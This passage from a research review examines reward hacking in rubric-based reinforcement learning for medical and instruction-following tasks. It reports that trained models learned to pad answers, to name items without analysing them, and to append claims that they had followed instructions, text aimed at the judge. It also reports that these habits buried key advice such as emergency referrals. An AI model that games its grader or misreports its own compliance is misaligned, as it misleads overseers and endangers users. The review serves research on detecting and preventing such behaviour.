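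Late in the weak-judge medical run, nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight was for content that no panel model could find. This doesn't mean that two thirds of all the added text was worthless, because each rate covers only the most recent 25 steps. The panel found that the answers improved earlier in the run, with its score rising from 0.25 at the start to 0.38 at step 250, before levelling off and ending at 0.36.

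That plateau may also explain some of the rise in the exploitation rate. Once a model meets few new criteria, even a constant number of judging errors will make up a larger share of the new credits. But the weak judge's score kept rising until around the end of training, while the panel's did not, so undeserved credit was also accumulating.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4, one of the panel models, wrote a sentence on each explaining why the judge had made the mistake, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds.

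In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. For example, a criterion might ask for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the judge would accept a few unexplained examples.

In another 34.6%, the judge counted something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out. For example, it might credit a recommendation even though the criterion also required an explanation of why it was necessary and the answer gave none.

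The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, in which the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim. For the criterion about plasma and red cells in the table above, this would mean accepting a sentence that says only that blood changes during pregnancy.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. In all three, the judge gives credit for text that touches on a point without fully making it, such as a list with no explanations or advice with no reasons. In the ProRubric study's test on edited answers, naming an item without analysing it raised the reward, which suggests that a model can gain reward by writing such text.

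The reliability of the exploitation rate depends on how accurate the panel is. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel models and both training judges against experts' verdicts on about 3,200 medical criteria, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The strong judge did about as well as the panel models, so some of the 15% to 21% that the panel rejected under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. The test used different questions, and its answers came from older models, but it gives more reason to trust the panel over the weak judge than over the strong one.

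*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier work for overlooking what makes judges vulnerable, and introduces a test environment in which the judge has a known bias. Researchers can then see whether the model learns to exploit that bias during training. This tests cause more directly than comparing two judges that differ in many ways.

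### Text addressed to the judge

Some added text isn't about the user's subject. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts what trained models put around their answers on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with instructions such as writing in capital letters. The starting model ended 10 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, and one answer included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. After GRPO training with the Rubric-ARM reward, 133 answers ended this way, 56 of them with such a claim, and 117 opened with a bold line or a heading.

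These additions made the trained model worse at following instructions. On IFEval, it broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters. IFEval also has a looser scoring rule that checks each answer without its first line, last line and formatting. The model's accuracy was 12 points higher under that rule, so many of its failures came from text around an answer that was otherwise right.

Other rewards in the same comparison didn't have this effect. A model trained with a reward called Rubric-RM ended only 17 answers with a summary or self-assessment, although it broke 34% of the capitalization instructions. Models trained with ReVeR, the method that the paper proposes, ended 15 to 23 answers this way, and at most two of those included a claim of compliance.

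## Does the main advice get lost in the longer text?

A long answer can fail a patient even if every sentence is true, because the most important instruction may be hard to find or missing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked for this problem by scoring the same medical models on both coverage and appropriateness. Additive training raised coverage slightly and cut appropriateness by more than half.

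### What the two scores check

The coverage score uses about ten criteria per HealthBench conversation. The appropriateness score uses 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, but only about two apply to a typical answer. Missing one criterion can therefore halve an answer's appropriateness score but usually lowers its coverage score much less, so points on the two scales aren't equivalent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, graded both.

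The consensus criteria cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, hedging and asking for missing context. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) examined 453 HealthBench conversations that physicians had placed in a single category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 depended on facts the user hadn't given. Sending everyone to hospital would be wrong in many of these conversations, and the criteria on emergencies don't simply reward caution. When facts are missing, HealthBench accepts an answer that asks for them or explains what to do in each likely situation.

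After additive training, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness ended between 24.3 and 28.4 in all three runs, so the fall isn't due to a single seed. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

The researchers also retrained the 4B model and scored it every 50 steps on 300 questions. Appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 at step 300. About three fifths of the decline came in the first sixth of training, so stopping somewhat early would not have prevented it.

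### Two answers

The emergency reply mentioned earlier includes the advice to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters (roughly 350 words) of other text, and the person reading it may have little time.

In the other case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply, each worth five points. The first requires a suitably urgent referral that isn't alarmist, or so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the answer to ask for missing information or give advice for the likely situations. The model with additive training wrote 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both criteria as unmet. The model trained with ProRubric met both in 5,277 characters, which is still almost 900 words.

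The two cases show different failures. The 911 advice was buried, but according to the judge, the long fever answer also failed to handle the missing information at all. The ProRubric study reports where the key advice appeared for only one answer, so the fall in appropriateness doesn't show how often advice was buried and how often it was absent.

Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, also graded the answers. For 27.5% of all consensus criteria that add points, Doubao-lite gave the starting model's answers a pass and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them a fail. After additive training, the share was 44% to 46%. Perhaps the long answers often contained the advice and only the more lenient judge credited it, but that judge may also have credited advice that wasn't there.

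### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

One training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth a total of 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user already said, is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury is worth 7. An answer that repeats the accident and calls whiplash a common injury but leaves out the warning signs gains 15 points and misses out on 10.

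Other researchers have described the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that meeting additional criteria can offset failures on essential ones. Its reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine credit that should depend on something else being right. For instance, an answer with wrong facts shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence, but simply adding up the scores awards it anyway.

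### Criteria that must hold together

The ProRubric study's remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit only for complete groups. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight. The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds.

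Here is an invented rubric with two groups of criteria. The urgency group contains "go to an emergency department now" (weight 4) and "names warning signs" (weight 2). The home-care group contains hydration and fever medicine (weight 2 each).

| Answer meets | Additive reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency advice, warning signs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warning signs, hydration, fever medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 |
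| Emergency advice, hydration | 0.6 | 0 |

These answers all get the same sum. Grouping ranks the answer with a complete urgency group first, as it should, but it also ranks an answer without the emergency advice above one that gives it. All-or-nothing credit can therefore penalize an answer with the right decision for missing a smaller point.

Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving on one criterion. If the model meets each criterion $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, the gain in expected reward per unit of $p_i$ is

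$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

In the example, going from never to always giving the emergency advice adds 0.4 to the reward under the sum. With grouping, it adds 0.6 times the chance that the answer also names warning signs, which is 0.54 if that chance is 90% and 0.12 if it is 20%. The model gains most by completing groups it already almost completes, and these may not include the group with the decisive advice.

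Before training, ProRubric uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to divide each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph that describes a good answer and ends with a condition for failure. The training judge then gives one verdict per paragraph. In the car accident example, the 32 criteria became four paragraphs, on recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected examinations and tests (36) and clear communication (20).

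The reward still adds up points across the rubric's paragraphs, so an answer that fails the one about the emergency can earn 174 of the 233 points (75%) from the other three. Some failure conditions also require more text. An answer fails the paragraph on tests unless it includes CT scans of both painful regions, and it fails the one on communication unless it closes with a summary of the main safety message. Such conditions may help explain why ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters.

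### Editing answers before training

The test on 300 edited answers, described earlier for the additive reward, also covered the other formulas. The table shows how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale. "Grouped" means the original criteria, sorted into groups with their wording unchanged, and "overall rating" means implicit aggregation.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped | Overall rating | ProRubric |
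|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the additive reward, naming an item is the only edit in the table with a large effect (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7). Recommending a needless test or dropping the key advice changes the reward no more than a paraphrase does. If the effects add, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item gains about six points.

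Grouping the criteria removes the reward gained by just naming an item, as intended, but dropping the key advice lowers each of the four rewards only slightly. For grouped criteria, the formula suggests a reason. If the starting model's answer already fails a group, removing something else from that group doesn't lower the reward. These tests support the claim that summing the criteria encourages superficial mentions, but they don't show that grouping protects the main advice.

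When the researchers added substantial material that was correct and relevant but that no criterion required, the additive reward rose by 22.7 points, about three times the gain from naming an item. Both kinds of addition also made answers more repetitive or less focused. The pass rate on a separate criterion, which requires answers to include only helpful material and avoid repetition, fell by 25 points after the substantial additions and by 17 after the names. Medical detail that looks useful can therefore bury advice at least as much as text with little content.

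ProRubric's reward has the same weakness. In another test, the researchers compared adding material at the end of an answer with working the same material into it. In the 35 medical cases where the two versions were of similar length, the additive reward rose by about 41 points for both, while ProRubric's rose by 49 and 52 points, respectively. Training with ProRubric therefore still strongly rewards longer answers, provided the additions have some substance.

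### Training with the same criteria and another formula

The next table shows the 4B models after training, with appropriateness scores from three judges. GPT-5.6-luna is an OpenAI model.

| Reward | Coverage (DeepSeek) | Appropriateness (DeepSeek) | Appropriateness (Doubao-lite) | Appropriateness (GPT-5.6-luna) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 33.7 |
| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 | 69.8 | 14.4 |
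| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 73.9 | 22.4 |
| One overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 77.8 | 21.6 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 75.9 | 20.3 |

By DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or almost a third. The lowest of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, above the highest additive run at 28.4. The overall rating and ProRubric each recovered about 38% of the lost points. None of the three methods reduced coverage.

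At 8B, the overall rating scored highest, at 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for additive training. ProRubric's rewriting therefore isn't needed for most of the improvement in medicine. All-or-nothing credit isn't needed for most of it either. At 4B, a version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per paragraph scored 36.3, and one with a single paragraph for the whole checklist scored 36.9, though with lower coverage.

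Some of ProRubric's benefit came from delaying the decline. In the retrained models, ProRubric was at 50.3 after 50 steps, when additive training had already fallen to 35.9. Between steps 50 and 300, ProRubric lost another 15.0 points and additive training lost another 12.1.

Lv and colleagues' results suggest that strict rules can lower scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of three rewards and tested it on 500 HealthBench questions. A plain sum scored 56.7, while a rule that removed all credit for a criterion whose prerequisite had failed scored 54.6. Their own method, GEAR, reduces the credit gradually and scored 62.9. It keeps a fifth of the credit when a strong prerequisite fails, such as getting the diagnosis right. If the judge is 90% confident that an answer explains a treatment properly but only 10% confident that the diagnosis is right, the treatment criterion counts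 as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

These are coverage-type scores, so they don't show whether GEAR protects the main advice. GEAR's strict rule also follows a map of prerequisites, whereas the rule in the ProRubric study requires every criterion in a group to hold. Still, the result is a reason not to assume all-or-nothing credit is generally better than a sum.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found even less benefit from changing the formula. With the criteria and verdicts fixed, neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved grading. But the test only graded existing answers, and a formula that works reasonably well on ordinary answers can still fail once a model has been trained on it for hundreds of steps.

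### Missing penalties or the sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues explain differently why answers can get worse as rubric scores rise. A rubric can list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but not every way it might become bloated, tangential or subtly false. They think the reward therefore lacks penalties for these faults. However, all their runs used a summed reward, so they couldn't separate the effect of missing penalties from the effect of summing.

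The ProRubric study attributes the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. Its best evidence is the run that grouped the criteria but kept their original wording. Appropriateness rose by 8.9 points in that run, although it used the same requirements as additive training and no new penalties.

The run with one overall rating is weaker evidence because it changed the formula and may also have added some of the missing penalties. A judge that rates the whole answer can mark it down for faults that no criterion mentions, and the edited answers suggest that it did. Adding the needless test lowered the overall rating by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade it.

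The researchers also tried adding penalties to the sum, but tripling the weight of critical criteria and penalizing needless tests left appropriateness at 25.3. This is evidence against reweighting as a remedy, but a weak test of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because the penalties covered only 2.6% of the criteria and none was for burying the main advice. Removing the explicit failure conditions from ProRubric lowered its score from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given the variation between runs. Adding a single criterion on directness, scope and fit raised the score for additive training to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did.

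The two explanations are compatible, and both probably hold. The sum contributes to the loss, since changing it reduced the loss with the same criteria. But the results don't show that the sum causes all of the loss, because more than 60% of the loss at 4B remained under every alternative formula in the table.

### How far to trust the appropriateness score

A language model scores the answers, and the size of the drop depends heavily on which model is used. Additive training lowered the score by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite. Doubao-lite also gave the model trained on overall ratings almost the same score as the starting model. All three judges rated answers less appropriate after additive training and scored the other formulas higher than the additive one, but the highest-scoring alternative differed by judge.

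The researchers compared the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 60,896 physician verdicts on the consensus criteria. Its balanced F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight, was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On emergency referrals, both scored 0.65. The physicians had graded answers collected for HealthBench in 2025, so this test doesn't show how well the judge handles the trained models' much longer answers.

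Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians disagreed about these criteria in 22.5% of cases, including 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about seeking context. *RubricsTree* (2026), which used the criteria in its training experiments, nevertheless describes them as unambiguous. Random disagreement would tend to obscure a difference between two models rather than create one. A judge biased against long answers could create one, though judges more often favor long answers.

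Another objection is that the starting model's answers happen to suit the criteria. The ProRubric study attributes the model's high appropriateness to conservative answers that miss most of the detailed requirements. If so, part of the fall in appropriateness comes from losing a cautious style that the consensus criteria favour. But when the researchers trained the 4B model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and it scored about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Imitation differs from reinforcement learning in more than the reward, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the additive reward, but it does show that covering more of the detailed criteria needn't make answers less appropriate. The comparison between additive training and the other formulas doesn't depend on the starting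 model's style.

The strongest objection is that the score partly measures length. Under the fever criterion, a referral should not be overly verbose, so a long answer can fail for being long. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it means a lower score isn't independent evidence that length did harm. The published scores combine all seven themes, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from criteria that penalize length.

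A separate test suggests that wordiness wasn't the only problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 of the medical questions for appropriateness on four general criteria: whether the answer puts the main request first, fits the user's circumstances, avoids repetition and unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The score is the average of the four pass rates, so failures on repetition alone could lower it by at most 25 points. It fell by 28.9 after additive training, so answers must have become worse on at least one other criterion, although putting the main request first is also harder in a long answer. Halving the token limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1.

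## Did people, or judges who never saw the rubric, prefer the longer answers?

In medicine, language models that compared two whole answers without a rubric mostly chose the shorter answers, which came from the model before rubric training. In the main study with human judges, which covered research plans, experts preferred the rubric-trained model, but that model had trained under a strict length limit.

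### The same three judges, with and without the rubric

The appropriateness score still depends on written criteria. In a rubric-free comparison, a judge sees only the question and two answers, and decides which is better. Mahmoud and colleagues used this method on the medical run with the strong training judge, comparing the starting model with the last checkpoint on 500 prompts. The three panel judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each rated both answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then gave each answer an overall rating. The researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders and averaged the ratings, because a model may favor whichever answer comes first.

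The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models judged both times, so the reversal comes from what they were asked to assess, not from a change of judges.

An appendix table leaves out prompts where either verdict was a tie. On the 432 that remain, the shares are 86.3% and 82.2%. The rubric favored the trained model while the rubric-free verdict favored the starting model on 304 of these prompts, and the opposite happened on only eight. These counts don't quite fit the headline percentages, though the direction is the same in both. If the headline figures are shares of all 500 prompts, dropping the ties should have removed at least 93 prompts, but only 68 are missing. Perhaps the researchers combined the three judges' ratings differently for the two sets of figures.

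The next table gives the average ratings without the rubric, for these prompts and for HealthBench. The changes come from unrounded ratings.

| Rating | Medical: start | End | Change | HealthBench: start | End | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 | 5.44 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 | 4.36 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 | 4.04 | −1.38 |
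| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 | 5.56 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 | 5.14 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.64 | 4.41 | −0.24 |

On the prompts that resembled the training questions, answers improved only in completeness, and their conciseness fell by nearly three times as much.

The same pattern was much weaker on HealthBench. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the starting model on 407 of the 718 untied prompts, or 57%. The rubric-based and rubric-free verdicts agreed on 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 27.8% of the medical ones. Answers had also grown less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length rather than 2.8 times.

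The overall rating fell furthest in the run where answers grew most. With the weak training judge, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length and the rating fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for the strong-judge run in the same analysis. But three results can't show that length was responsible, because the weak judge also gave far more credit for claims that the answers didn't make.

### What the judges had to look for

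The rubric-free judges weren't free of criteria. Their instructions define each rating, and several of the definitions count against long answers.

Judges score conciseness on its own scale, where the top mark requires that "every sentence earns its place." Padding also appears in the description of the middle of the relevance scale, so an answer can lose points twice for the same superfluous paragraph. Judges are also told to pay special attention to false claims, and that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate.

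The scale for factual correctness is less obviously biased. It is based on the number of errors, not the error rate. An answer with no detectable errors gets a 7, one with one or two minor errors gets a 5, one with three or four errors gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. Suppose a short answer makes ten claims and gets one wrong, while a long answer makes 30 and gets three wrong. The short answer should get a 5 and the long one a 3, though both have an error rate of 10%. Counting errors is defensible, but it can lower the rating of a longer answer even when its error rate is no higher.

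The judges rated the separate qualities first and the overall quality last, with instructions to weigh all factors as they saw fit. Averaging the changes in the four ratings other than conciseness gives a rough idea of how much conciseness matters. The average is −0.26 on the medical prompts and +0.05 on HealthBench. By this calculation, the trained model does slightly worse on the medical prompts even if conciseness is ignored, while the preference for the starting model on HealthBench depends on how much a judge cares about conciseness. The calculation is crude because the ratings aren't independent. A judge that has just complained about padding may also rate relevance lower.

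Neutral instructions would not necessarily have been fairer. Dubois and colleagues found that model judges favor detailed answers when nothing corrects for length, so a warning about padding might only cancel out an existing bias. Mahmoud and colleagues show that the trained model's answers lose when judges are told to count padding and errors against them. They don't report a run without those warnings, so it is unknown how often the answers would lose with a reader who had no such instructions.

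The ratings also conflict with the separate claim audit that Rezaei and colleagues published in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. That audit found about five false claims in the starting model's average HealthBench answer, which would earn a 1 on this scale. The panel gave the same model's HealthBench answers 4.78 for factual correctness, a score closer to one or two errors. Either judges that read whole answers overlook many false claims, or the audit was too strict. Factual errors increased with training by both measures, but the two measures differ considerably on how common errors were before training.

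### Blind comparisons in a second study

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared 300 pairs of medical answers without a rubric. The pairs came from three 4B models trained with different seeds. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, saw the prompt and two anonymous answers. They had to consider, in this order, whether an answer addresses the question, suits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length. Length therefore counts here too, but it has no separate rating.

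Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the verdict was the same both times. The table includes the same comparison for models trained with the study's own reward, ProRubric. The last column leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts and averages the results across the three seeds.

| Training reward | Judge | Starting model wins | Tie or inconsistent | Trained model wins | Starting model's share of decided pairs |
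|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Additive | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 | 65.7% |
| Additive | GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 | 93.6% |
| ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 104 | 132 | 33.1% |
| ProRubric | GPT-5.6-luna | 162 | 98 | 40 | 80.2% |

Both judges preferred the starting model to the one with additive training, but by very different margins. Of all 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model in 45% and the trained model in 24%, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model in only 16 (about 5%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.7% has a standard deviation of 13.2 points across the three seeds, so its preference might be much weaker or stronger for another training run.

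The two judges reached opposite conclusions about ProRubric, whose answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the decided pairs, so length alone didn't stop it from preferring an answer. In other subjects, the two judges also sometimes preferred the longer answers, and in writing they almost always did.

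DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference for ProRubric is odd given that the same judge scored ProRubric 36.8 for appropriateness and the starting model 54.1. The two measures treat completeness differently. A judge comparing whole answers can decide that extra detail is worth some repetition, but an answer that buries the referral fails the appropriateness criterion on referrals, whatever else it contains.

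There may also be a bias, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the paragraphs that ProRubric uses as its rubric, and a model trained to satisfy them might produce answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers. When the researchers had Doubao-lite write the paragraphs instead, appropriateness changed by less than two points. That is reassuring, but it was a single training run, and they didn't repeat the blind comparison with it. GPT-5.6-luna, which had no part in writing the paragraphs, strongly preferred the starting model.

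### When the judge is related to the training judge

The measured gain in coverage also depends on the judge. The next table shows the 4B model's coverage gain from additive training under two judges: Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge Doubao-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also lists the losses in appropriateness for comparison.

| Judge | Change in coverage | Change in appropriateness |
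|---|---:|---:|
| Doubao-lite | +17.7 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |

A researcher using only Doubao-lite's scores would conclude that training brought a large gain with a modest downside, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores for the same answers show a small gain with a very large downside.

One explanation is that the model learned over 300 training steps what Doubao-mini gives credit for. If Doubao-lite has similar weaknesses, such as accepting a passing mention as a full discussion, it will credit the same text. The ProRubric study gives this explanation and concludes that a judge similar to the one used in training understates the damage.

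Doubao-lite also seems to reward length more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. Halving the token limit for additive training lowered coverage by 2.8 points under Doubao-lite and 0.7 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A version of ProRubric with partial credit, which produced longer answers than the standard version, scored 2.2 points higher than it under Doubao-lite and 0.8 higher under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both comparisons come from a single seed. Doubao-lite may score long answers higher in general, or it may share a weakness with the training judge, and the results fit both explanations equally well. Distinguishing them would require testing Doubao-lite on a model trained under a different judge.

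A judge from the same company as the training judge isn't always more lenient toward the trained model. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5.4 preferred the starting model on 73.0% of prompts, even though it comes from the same company as the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. That was slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro (72.4%) or Claude Opus 4.6 (68.0%). Overall ratings were lower for the trained model than for the starting model, with the largest drop from Gemini 3 Pro (1.39 points) and the smallest from Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74). All three judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete, less accurate and much less concise.

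Judges can also rank models similarly while giving them very different scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna ranked 11 of the ProRubric study's models for appropriateness in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84), although GPT-5.6-luna's scores were far lower. A ranking that holds across unrelated judges is better evidence than the size of the gap between models in any one judge's scores.

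### Do model judges agree with experts?

Both studies checked their judges against experts, using a measure called macro-F1 or balanced F1. For one kind of verdict, say "pass", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of passes that judge and expert share, $FP$ the number that only the judge gives, and $FN$ the number that only the expert gives. The same formula gives a score for "fail", and the macro-F1 is the average of the two. This stops a judge from doing well by always giving the commoner verdict. If experts pass 70% of criteria, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for passes but 0 for failures, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

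The three panel models in Mahmoud and colleagues scored about as well in science (0.79 to 0.81) as in the medical test described earlier (about 0.80). Judging the medical criteria separately instead of all at once changed agreement by less than 1.5 points out of 100.

On HealthBench's consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement as a judge, below the average physician's 0.65 and GPT-4.1's 0.71. The ProRubric study quotes the GPT-4.1 figure from the HealthBench researchers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57. On global health it scored 0.69, above the physicians' 0.65.

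These numbers don't show that the panel is a better judge than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge can fairly easily tell whether an answer names three symptoms, but physicians often disagree about whether a referral is urgent enough.

The bigger problem is that both tests checked only verdicts on single criteria. In the rubric-free comparisons, a model judges which of two whole answers is better, and neither study checked those verdicts against a doctor's. A model could be good at spotting whether an answer mentions dehydration and still weigh completeness against brevity differently from a doctor.

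### What people preferred

Of these studies, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) has the largest human comparison of a rubric-trained model with its starting model. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to write plans for research goals. A language model extracted the goals and their rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans during training.

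Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans from the two models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans and had 45 minutes per comparison, about 225 hours in total.

| Question | Trained model's share |
|---|---:|
| Which plan would be more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
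| Which proposes the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less complexity? | 36.4% |

Research experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, rating them 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's. But they found the trained model's plans less clear and more complicated. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of model judges similarly rated the trained model's medical answers less focused, though more complete, and did not prefer them overall.

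Length control is one likely reason for the difference. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues saw plans become much longer, which they attributed to longer plans being more likely to meet rubric items and to judges preferring long text. In the final training runs, the model could reason at any length, but a plan of more than 750 words lost 1 point from a maximum reward of 1, so even a perfect plan would earn nothing. The 11,700-character medical answers in the ProRubric study were more than twice as long as this limit allows.

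The starting model kept to the required format, including the word limit, in over 99% of validation samples, so both models' plans were normally under 750 words. But the results section doesn't report how long the compared plans were. A 700-word plan could have competed with a 400-word one, so the 70% could include some preference for longer plans.

Two other choices probably helped the trained model. Its training judge credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, including efficiency and the absence of overlooked flaws. The researchers also used an early checkpoint, from step 100, for the human study. After about 120 steps, scores from the training judge kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, no longer kept pace, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. Mahmoud and colleagues used the final checkpoint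 of a run in their comparison, without selecting an earlier one.

On average, the experts preferred the trained model's plans, but they often disagreed about individual goals. All three chose the same plan for only 33 goals, and for 31 of these they chose the trained model's. If each expert had an independent 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan on every goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous choices for the trained model and three against it. The observed 31 and two are very close to that, so the experts may have agreed little about which goals the trained model handled better.

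This study also offers a test of model judges on whole texts. Three frontier models followed the same guidelines as the experts, and the researchers measured how well the two majority verdicts matched using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.297. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, the models and the experts agreed about 65% of the time. Model judges are better than chance at predicting what experts prefer, but they are often wrong about a particular pair. Averages over hundreds of pairs, like those in the medical comparisons, are more reliable unless the errors favor one side, as they would if the judges disliked long answers.

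In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three ordinary users also compared answers blind, alongside several model judges. The paper calls this a small-scale sanity check with too little data for firm statistical conclusions. The check also couldn't isolate the rubric's effect, because the reward combines the rubric with an overall rating and code that checks features such as word counts.

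A brief literature search found no study in which clinicians compared a rubric-trained model's medical answers with those of its starting model. The ProRubric study involved no human subjects and lists human studies as a next step. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 blinded choices that more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made between answers from 13 language models, and examines whether the clinicians favored longer answers. It doesn't describe the models as trained with rubric rewards.

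*Preferred, Not Safer* also asked clinicians to rate answers from −2 to +2 on several aspects of clinical quality, and it reports that the answers they preferred were not reliably the safer ones. Even if clinicians preferred the longer answers from a rubric-trained model, those answers would still need a separate safety check.

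## Does the loss remain when answers are kept to similar length?

In medicine, almost all of the loss in appropriateness remained when researchers trained a model to write answers 42% shorter, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's. The only additively trained model that wrote answers close to the original length had also learned much less, so nobody has cleanly separated the effect of length from training's other effects.

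Researchers have tried to control for length in four ways, and each can show something different.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower token limit during training | Whether a model that learns to write less still gives worse advice | Answers may stay far above their original length |
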